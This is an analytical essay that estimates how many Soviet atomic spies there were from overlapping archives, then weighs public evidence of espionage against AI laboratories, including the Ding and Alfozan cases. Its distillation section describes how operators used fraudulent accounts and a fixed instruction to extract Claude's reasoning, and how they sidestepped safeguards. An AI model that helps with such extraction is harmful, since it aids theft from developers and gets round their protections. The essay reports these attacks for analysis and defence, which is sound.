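Statisticians can sometimes use two incomplete lists of a group's members to estimate how many members are missing from both. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If half the animals in the second catch have marks, the ecologists had probably marked about half the population.

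Here the decrypted cables can serve as one catch and Vassiliev's notebooks as the other. Call the number of atomic sources in the cables *a*, the number in the notebooks *b*, and the number in both *m*. The estimated total, with a standard correction for small numbers, is

*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Five of the ten appear in the cables: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, McNutt and Norwood. The same five appear in the notebooks, along with Broda, Cairncross and Seborer. So *a* is 5, *b* is 8 and *m* is 5, and the formula gives 6 × 9 / 6 − 1 = 8. This calculation and the others below are the reference's own.

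The result is wrong because Koval and Nunn May already bring the total to ten. The usual formula for the margin of error also gives zero, because everyone in the cables appears in the notebooks too.

The method assumes that appearing on one list does not affect a person's chance of appearing on the other, and that everyone has some chance of appearing on each. Neither is true here. Both lists come from the KGB, so an agent who generated a lot of KGB paperwork was likely to appear on both, while a GRU source had almost no chance of appearing on either.

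The figures for cover names of all kinds point to the same bias. The Wilson Center's index counts nearly 200 cover names that both sources identify, more than 60 that only the notebooks identify, and nearly 30 that only the cables identify. With round numbers of 230 identifications in the cables, 260 in the notebooks and 200 in both, the formula gives a total of 299 people, only nine more than the roughly 290 the two sources already identify. Yet more than half the cover names in the index have no known owner. The comparison is rough because many of those names occur in only one of the sources, but it suggests that some people are easy to identify in both and others in neither.

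A list from outside the KGB's records gives a very different answer. Three of the ten came to light in other ways: Nunn May through Gouzenko, Koval through a Russian award, and Seborer through an FBI informant. Only Seborer is also among the eight in the notebooks, so the formula gives 9 × 4 / 2 − 1 = 17. If he was not GODSEND, there is no match and the result is 35. The estimate depends too heavily on that one identification to count as a measurement. It is probably also too high, because Nunn May and Koval worked for the GRU and were unlikely to match anyone in the KGB's files.

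### What an analyst could have said, from 1946 to 2019

The number of sources known to the public rose from one to ten over 73 years.

| Year | Named sources known to the public | Added since the row above | Others for whom there was evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 1 | Nunn May | Whoever gave the KGB its list of atomic scientists (secret) |
| 1950 | 3 | Fuchs, Greenglass | Hall (secret) |
| 1995 | 4 | Hall | PERS and QUANTUM, both unidentified |
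| 1999 | 5 | Norwood | PERS and QUANTUM |
| 2009 | 9 | Koval (in 2007), Broda, McNutt, Cairncross | GODSEND; the visitor to the New York consulate |
| 2019 | 10 | Seborer | The visitor |

(The press had exposed Cairncross as a Soviet agent decades before 2009. The table adds him when the notebooks tied him to the atomic file.)

In 1946, four years before Fuchs's arrest, the authorities already had a clue to him. His name was scribbled in a notebook found among the Canadian spy papers, according to Time's *SPIES*. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner decoded part of the KGB's list of scientists. An analyst who knew of both the notebook and the list could have counted one proven source and very probably another.

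Public accusations then went beyond what had been proved. The House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Report on atomic espionage* (1949) covers the case of Weinberg and the Communist organiser Steve Nelson, and that of Hiskey and Arthur Adams. The KGB's file lists Weinberg as a target and Hiskey as an unknowing source. But the Wilson Center's index says Adams headed the GRU's station of officers without diplomatic cover until early 1946, so the KGB's file cannot rule out that Hiskey gave information to the GRU.

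In a top secret memorandum dated 22 August 1950, codebreakers at the Armed Forces Security Agency, the NSA's predecessor, wrote that the FBI had "completely identified and arrested" all the major figures in the KGB's atomic ring (AFSA 1950). They expected ordinary FBI work to find the remaining "lesser personalities". Yet the same memorandum names Hall and Sax as people who had supplied atomic information and were living freely in Chicago. The FBI could not arrest them because the only evidence was in the decrypted messages. AFSA could still say that all the ring's major figures had been arrested because it defined the ring as the people around Gold and Julius Rosenberg, and Hall and Sax had dealt with the KGB directly.

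Apart from Nunn May, whose case was already public, six of the ten sources are missing from the memorandum: Broda, Norwood, Cairncross, McNutt, Koval and Seborer. The memorandum also lists an atomic scientist who probably never existed. In a telegram of September 1944, the KGB reported that Rosenberg and someone called CHESTER had met to pay their Communist Party dues. AFSA took CHESTER for an unidentified scientist and had a suspect, whose name is withheld in the released copy. CHESTER was the KGB's name for Oppenheimer at the time, but he was running Los Alamos and is unlikely to have been paying dues with Rosenberg. ECHO, a Party official in New York who had introduced Rosenberg to the KGB, was also called CHESTER and is a much better fit.

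AFSA also wrongly describes Sax as a scientist and Greenglass, a machinist, as an "atomic scientist". A reader who relied on its labels would have counted five scientists (Fuchs, Greenglass, Hall, Sax and CHESTER), though only three of them were sources on the bomb.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published its own account, *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, in April 1951. Time magazine reported the committee's conclusion that Fuchs was by far the most damaging spy. Seborer was still working for the US Navy in Washington that month.

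The 1995 releases added only Hall to the public list of named sources, but they also showed that PERS and QUANTUM had supplied information. A careful analyst could then have counted four named sources and probably six in all. Anyone who believed the "Perseus" story would have counted seven, including Hall twice. Klehr and Haynes regard the story as Russian disinformation meant to protect Hall, who was alive and had not yet been exposed when it appeared.

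Norwood could also have been counted twice in 1999, because she is TINA in the cable of September 1945 but HOLA in Vasili Mitrokhin's notes. *The Haunted Wood*, published the same year, did less to clarify the count than it might have because of the censorship that Haynes and Klehr describe.

In 2009, the notebooks revealed a new source, GODSEND, and identified PERS and ERIC. They also removed QUANTUM from the count by showing that this source had never had a known place in the project. An analyst that year could have counted ten sources and named nine of them, and Klehr and Haynes named the remaining one ten years later.

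### How long identification took

The next table shows the delay from the first year each person is known, or in Seborer's case thought, to have supplied atomic information. It omits Cairncross because he was exposed as an agent and linked to the bomb at different times. Seborer's starting date comes from The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), and no known document confirms it.

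| Source | Supplying information | Publicly identified | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn May | by 1945 | 1946 | at least 1 |
| Greenglass | 1944 | 1950 | 6 |
| Fuchs | 1941 | 1950 | 9 |
| Hall | 1944 | 1995 | 51 |
| Norwood | by 1945 | 1999 | at least 54 |
| Koval | 1944 | 2007 | 63 |
| McNutt | 1944 | 2009 | 65 |
| Broda | 1942 | 2009 | 67 |
| Seborer | 1944 | 2019 | 75 |

The public learned of three of the nine within a decade and of the other six only after half a century. The early cases depended on a defector or a confession. Gouzenko brought papers out of the Soviet embassy, Fuchs confessed, and Gold's statements led to the arrest of Greenglass. Otherwise, a name could become public only when an archive opened or the Russian government chose to honour an agent.

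American secrecy caused much of the delay in counting Hall and Seborer. The codebreakers had Hall's name by 1950, and the FBI had Seborer's by 1955. Hall was added to the public count 45 years later, and Seborer 64 years later.

### Between ten and about sixteen

The lower end of the range is ten, the number of named sources. Two are less certain than the rest: Cairncross, whose link to the bomb depends on a margin note and Fitin's later claim, and Seborer, whose deliveries are undocumented. *The fourth atomic spy* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2021) nevertheless accepts Seborer as the fourth wartime spy at Los Alamos. A historian who rejected both men would have eight named sources, but would then have to add the unidentified visitor to the New York consulate.

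The KGB probably had few other sources. The lists of February 1944 and August 1945 went to the head of the KGB, and officers seeking credit had good reason to include everyone they had. Any other regular source would have to be missing from Vassiliev's notes or hidden from the head of the KGB. Adding the consulate visitor to the eight known KGB sources makes nine.

Most of the uncertainty is about the GRU. In 1940 its New York station sent about three times as many telegrams as the KGB's, so a reasonable upper estimate is that the GRU had eight atomic sources, as many as the KGB is known to have had. One would be Fuchs, who is already in the count. The other seven would be Koval, Nunn May and five people whom nobody has identified as GRU sources. That gives a total of sixteen.

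Hiskey could be one of the five, given his link to Adams. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist who worked in the Montreal laboratory and moved to the Soviet Union in 1950, is another long-standing suspect, though the case against him is unproven. A total well above sixteen would mean that the GRU had more atomic sources than the KGB, and that most of them were never found by the FBI or named in Gouzenko's papers or any later disclosure. That cannot be ruled out while the GRU's files stay closed, but there is no evidence for it.

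## Inferring who is targeting AI laboratories now

Historians needed more than seventy years and several archives to estimate that the Soviet Union had between ten and about sixteen atomic sources. Much less public evidence is available today about which governments are spying on AI laboratories, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable AI models. That evidence comes from a few criminal cases, what the companies choose to announce, and warnings by American officials.

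A spy could want an AI laboratory's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them can run the model. Stolen chip designs and training software would also help a rival build its own models. A rival can also pose as an ordinary customer and learn from a model's answers.

The distinctions used for Soviet atomic espionage are also useful for cases involving AI laboratories. The evidence in a case may show that a state asked for secrets (tasking), that someone tried to get them (attempt), that the person could reach them (access), or that the secrets left the company (loss). News reports often call all four "espionage".

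### Linwei Ding: a theft without a proven state

Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year uploading confidential company files to his personal cloud account. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release of January 2026, says he took details of Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. It does not mention model weights. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he had an intern use his Google badge while he was pitching in China, to make it look as if he was in the office.

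A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Within days, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published a brief that treated the verdict as an example of China using espionage to get round American export controls (FDD, 2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. Those counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions, which did not require that proof, still stand.

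Judge Chhabria acquitted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage because he saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

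The prosecution's evidence included Ding's application to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach the international level in computing power. The date was a problem for the prosecution because he applied in late 2023, months after his uploads had ended. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that at an earlier hearing, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding already intended to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded files in spring 2023. Ding downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, but that did not change the judge's mind.

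Chhabria sentenced him on 1 September to 12 months in prison less a day. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four others, under a law that does not require a criminal conviction for espionage. The department said that MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, had given Ding's company seed money in return for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing. China's commerce ministry says that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen secrets.

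The case therefore shows that the engineer had access to Google's material and stole it, but not that a state directed the theft (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

### A microphone, false applicants and stolen logins

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. A member of the Saudi royal family had been in regular contact with him and was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

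These are allegations, and his lawyer calls them "wholly out of character" and points out that prosecutors charged him only under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. If the allegations are true, they show an attempt by someone with access. The contact with the royal is suggestive, but a job offer does not show that anyone ordered him to plant a microphone.

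Anthropic disclosed another kind of attempt when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It told the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted the company and that it expects more of them (filing quoted in Constantin (2026), *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The quoted sentence does not name a state, and people also lie about who they are simply to get a salary. Anthropic warns separately in the filing that state-backed actors or competitors could pressure staff after they join.

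Around the same time, the security firm Proofpoint said that a group aligned with China had impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee in an attempt to steal the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). This is evidence of interest in American AI policy, but much weaker evidence of an effort to get the technology.

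Reports of poor security often appear alongside these cases, but they describe only the opportunity for spying. In December 2026 the Financial Times described Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, security reviews had placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale devised by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Former OpenAI staff had complained for years that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. That would help an intruder, but neither report shows that an intrusion had occurred.

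### Copying models through their answers

The largest body of evidence concerns distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Anthropic's model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

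By September Anthropic had named seven companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures. By far the largest is for operators linked to Alibaba, who had over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, from more than 3,500 accounts. Each request contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and the results became training material for Alibaba's own models. Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi.

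Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar campaign, which began on 1 July and tricked its models into revealing hidden reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. OpenAI could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot.

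American agencies made the same accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in an advisory. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the agencies date the activity to 2024. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the affected models.

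The companies and the agencies agree, but they may not be independent sources. The Venona cables and Vassiliev's notes support each other because they came from rival services. OpenAI says that it passed its findings to the government and to other laboratories through an industry body, so the agencies may partly be repeating what the companies told them. The companies making the accusations also compete with the firms they accuse. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who attributes the charges to "technological hegemony anxiety" and says that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but its complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of use, which Tian's point does not address. Tian also has an interest, as a former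 head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later.

If the companies' accounts are right, they have faced distillation attempts on a huge scale and have lost model answers and reasoning, but not weights. None of these disclosures includes an order from the Chinese government, and companies have their own commercial reasons to copy a better product.

| Case | State tasking | Attempt | Access | Loss |
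|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Not proved | Proved | Yes, as an employee | Chip and software secrets |
| Alfozan at OpenAI | Not charged | Alleged | Yes, as an employee | None alleged in the charge |
| False applicants at Anthropic | Not stated | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Not stated | Not stated |
| Logins of policy experts | Suspected | Yes, by Proofpoint's account | Not to a laboratory | No laboratory secrets reported |
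| Distillation | Not shown | Yes, by the companies' accounts | Through customer accounts | Answers and reasoning |

### How known incidents can double while attempts stay flat

The public hears of an incident only if somebody detects it and somebody then discloses it. In the simplest model,

known incidents = attempts × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose spies make 100 attempts on the laboratories in a year. The laboratories detect 20 of them, and the public learns of five of those. The next year there are again 100 attempts, but better monitoring raises the share detected from 20 to 25 per cent, and pressure from investors and regulators raises the share of detected attempts that are disclosed from 25 to 40 per cent. The public now learns of ten. A newspaper could truthfully report that known cases had doubled, even though the number of attempts had stayed the same.

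The growth in attempts equals the growth in known incidents divided by the growth in each share. Here that is 2 ÷ (1.25 × 1.6) = 1, so attempts did not grow. Known incidents can also understate the growth in attempts. If attempts doubled to 200 while better disguises cut the share detected to 10 per cent, the public would still hear of five.

The distillation figures show how hard this is with real data. In September, Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, nearly twelve times its February total. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them but was not on the February list. It may have started later, or Anthropic may have missed it. Exame reports that the shared instruction allowed Anthropic to treat all those accounts as one campaign. Operators who had varied the wording might have stayed hidden longer. Some of the growth is probably real, since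 Moonshot's 23 million exchanges between May and July exceed the February total for all three laboratories. However, nobody can calculate a rate from the two reports because they cover different periods.

The totals also depend on the unit of counting. Alibaba's activity can be counted as one campaign, 3,500 accounts or 151 million exchanges. In a count of campaigns, it counts as one, the same as Alfozan's microphone.

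A fall in the numbers is just as ambiguous. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claims that new defences cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning on its platform by 90 to 99 per cent, and that on some days the remainder was too small to measure. The defences may have worked, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Similarly, Soviet spying did not stop when New York's telegrams became mostly unreadable again in 1945.

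Disclosure also lags behind activity. Ding began uploading in May 2022, and the public learned of it when a grand jury indicted him in March 2024. A chart of incidents by year of announcement would place his theft two years late.

### Have new reporting duties changed what the public hears?

New laws could raise the share of incidents disclosed, but so far they have probably added little to the public count. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it covers the theft of model weights only when death or injury results. The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Under both laws, developers report to officials, so governments may learn more without newspapers learning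 more.

None of the cases above is known to have come out through either law. The Ding and Alfozan cases became public because prosecutors filed charges, and the companies volunteered the reports on distillation. Only Anthropic's statement about false applicants appeared in a legally required document, under the long-standing rule that a company selling shares to the public must describe its risks.

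Since 2023 the SEC has also required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so if it discloses more break-ins in 2027 than in 2026, analysts should first ask how many of them it would not have disclosed as a private company.

### Inferring spies from value

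Many security experts infer that AI companies are being targeted without waiting for cases to emerge. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, argues in *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, that AI companies are bigger targets because so much value is concentrated in a few of them. The cost of training a model also makes it more valuable to steal. Randy Watt, who runs a threat-assessment firm, told the newspaper, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." The chief executive of Strider, a private intelligence firm, says that states now target the biggest technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

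States have also shown that they can recruit insiders at technology companies. In 2022 a jury found a former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia by passing on private data about its critics. A government that recruited inside a social media company could presumably try the same at an AI laboratory.

All three men sell or invest in protection against spies, which gives them a reason to believe there are many. Still, the atomic record supports their basic inference. The KGB was asking detailed questions about uranium by April 1942, before the US Army had taken over the project. Anyone who assumed in 1943 that Moscow wanted the bomb's secrets would have been right, despite having almost no direct evidence.

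The same reasoner would have gotten the details wrong. The KGB's main source in 1943 was a chemist in Cambridge, although the University of Chicago, Oak Ridge and J. Robert Oppenheimer were the obvious targets.

Watt's ratio also fails the test if taken literally. In 1946 the public knew of one atomic spy, and adding six at large for each one caught gives a total of seven, which is too few. In 1950 the public knew of three, which gives 21, more than the upper estimate of sixteen. By 1995 four names were public, which gives 28. The estimates rise only because investigators had found and named more spies, while the actual number of spies stayed the same.

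A target's value also doesn't show when spies began to pursue it. A uranium bomb would have been as valuable to Stalin in January 1942 as in January 1943, but the KGB left Engelbert Broda alone throughout 1942 although it knew he was willing to help. Likewise, the value of AI models in 2026 doesn't show whether a government has increased its effort to steal them that year.

### Asking for direct evidence

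Chhabria's ruling is the clearest public example of the other approach. He accepted that Ding was a thief who had Chinese business partners and wanted Chinese government money, but still would not infer that Ding meant to help the Chinese state. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes him calling it "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime. He was judging one man under the criminal standard of proof and offered no opinion on how many spies there are. Similarly, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure how widespread distillation is in China.

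People who ask for direct evidence have good reason to distrust alarm. The Mint article opens with a scenario from OpenAI's training sessions, in which a stranger at a playground befriends an employee and turns out to be a spy. The article, published two months after Chhabria's ruling, also describes Ding as convicted of giving Google's secrets "to China". A hurried reader would take both as cases of foreign espionage, although the first is fictional and the espionage in the second is unproved. FBI Director Kash Patel's statement that protecting AI secrets is among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities is also easy to misread as evidence that spying has increased. If agents act on that priority, they will find more cases even if foreign services do nothing new.

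A lack of evidence of spying is no more reliable as a guide to who is targeting AI laboratories. As the San Francisco cables showed, it is informative only where activity would have left a visible trace, and no outsider knows how much of the spying on these laboratories leaves one.

This approach would have worked well for judging who was a Soviet atomic source. Analysts using it would have rejected the "Perseus" legend and the case against Oppenheimer. But they would have undercounted the sources, because direct evidence of most of them took more than half a century to reach the public.

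Requiring proof of tasking would also have missed some of the best sources at the start, because Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs both offered their help before any Soviet officer asked for it. An engineer who copies files today without instructions from anyone could likewise become a state's source a year later, but that possibility does not justify treating him as one now.

Value and capability are good grounds for assuming that several states want what the laboratories have. But establishing which states have acted, when, and with what result requires Chhabria's kind of evidence, even if it takes decades to arrive.

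### Where the atomic comparison breaks

The Manhattan Project was secret, and in 1941 Moscow had to work out from rumours whether a uranium bomb was worth pursuing. Governments today can easily see that AI is valuable, because companies advertise what their models can do and investors value the largest companies at around a trillion dollars. The KGB's slow escalation from rumour to main priority may therefore have no modern equivalent. This makes it safer to assume that states are interested, but the assumption is less useful for identifying who is targeting the laboratories, because every capable intelligence service and commercial rival can see the same value.

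The atomic spies worked inside the project or had access to its papers, and they depended on couriers. Someone distilling an AI model needs accounts and a way to pay, and a hacker can work from another continent. Counting recruits makes sense for Los Alamos but could miss most of the effort against an AI laboratory. Digital intrusion also leaves different evidence, since a laboratory's logs may record a theft that no witness saw, or nothing if the intruder was careful.

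The most serious difference is how useful a single theft can be. Stolen atomic papers were of little use until somebody translated them and turned them into factory designs, whereas a thief with stolen weights and enough suitable chips could run the model almost at once. The weights would not show the thief how to build the next model, though, and newer models would soon overtake the stolen one.

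Low success rates are therefore less comforting than they were in 1944. If each attempt has a chance *q* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. Halving the chance per attempt lowers this to 39 per cent. A single success could be enough to take everything that matters from a laboratory. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they rarely are, since a thief learns from failure.

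### Evidence of a change in priority

The best evidence that Soviet intelligence was targeting the bomb was the November 1942 order to London. The modern equivalent would be a written instruction to collect a named laboratory's model weights or training methods. A defector or an intercept might reveal one, but a government that obtained it would probably keep it secret, as the American government did with Venona.

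Persistence is easier for outsiders to observe. Anthropic says that Zhipu first targeted the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, then turned to an older Claude and another company's model when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. This suggests that Zhipu was willing to accept a substitute when its first choice became too difficult. An attacker ordered to obtain one particular capability would be more likely to keep targeting Fable and put in more effort. Anthropic also said in October 2026 that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade its defences against distillation. If it later reports one, that will be better evidence of the attacker's priorities than another hundred million exchanges.

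The questions that strangers ask are also informative. Moscow's seven questions of 1942 reflected more than idle curiosity. If staff at several laboratories reported that unconnected recruiters or "consultants" wanted the same details, such as how the company stores its weights, a natural explanation would be that they were working from the same instructions. Laboratories would have to compare reports to notice the pattern. Another sign would be a shift from targeting policy experts' logins to targeting those of the engineers who manage the weights. An intelligence service starting to hire machine-learning specialists would also be a sign, as the KGB asked for physicists in October 1945.

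Laboratories could also measure one of the unknowns in the incident model, the share of attempts that are detected. A security team could stage, say, 50 false approaches to staff in a year and count how many the staff report. If they report ten, the share detected is about 20 per cent for approaches of that kind. If they report twenty the following year, better vigilance alone should double the reports of real approaches. The test does not cover methods the team has not thought of, but it gives a measured figure in place of a guess. The figures are more useful if the laboratory files each incident under the date of the attempt.

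### Defences that need no culprit

Some protections make sense before any of this evidence exists, because they work against a state, a competitor or a dishonest employee. For weights, that means keeping few copies, giving few people access, and setting a hard limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold them. Ding spent about a year moving files to a personal account. Blocking such uploads would have hindered him whatever his motives, and a badge check that compared faces would have exposed the intern.

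The laboratories have begun to take some security measures. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, a building at Meta that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit, and recruits from the intelligence services who watch for internal risks at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Turnstiles do little against hackers or someone like Alfozan, who already worked inside the building, so limits on what each employee can see are probably more useful. At Los Alamos, such limits kept Oscar Seborer from learning much beyond the circuits he worked on.

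These measures slow people down, so companies put them off. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Restricting access to weights affects fewer people than restricting research discussions, so it is a less disruptive place to start.

Measures that depend on guessing the culprit are harder to justify. Several officials in the Trump administration consider employing Chinese nationals a weakness in itself. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, so excluding its citizens would seriously harm the laboratories, and it would not have kept out a Saudi engineer. A ban on foreigners at Los Alamos would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall, Greenglass or Seborer, who were American citizens.
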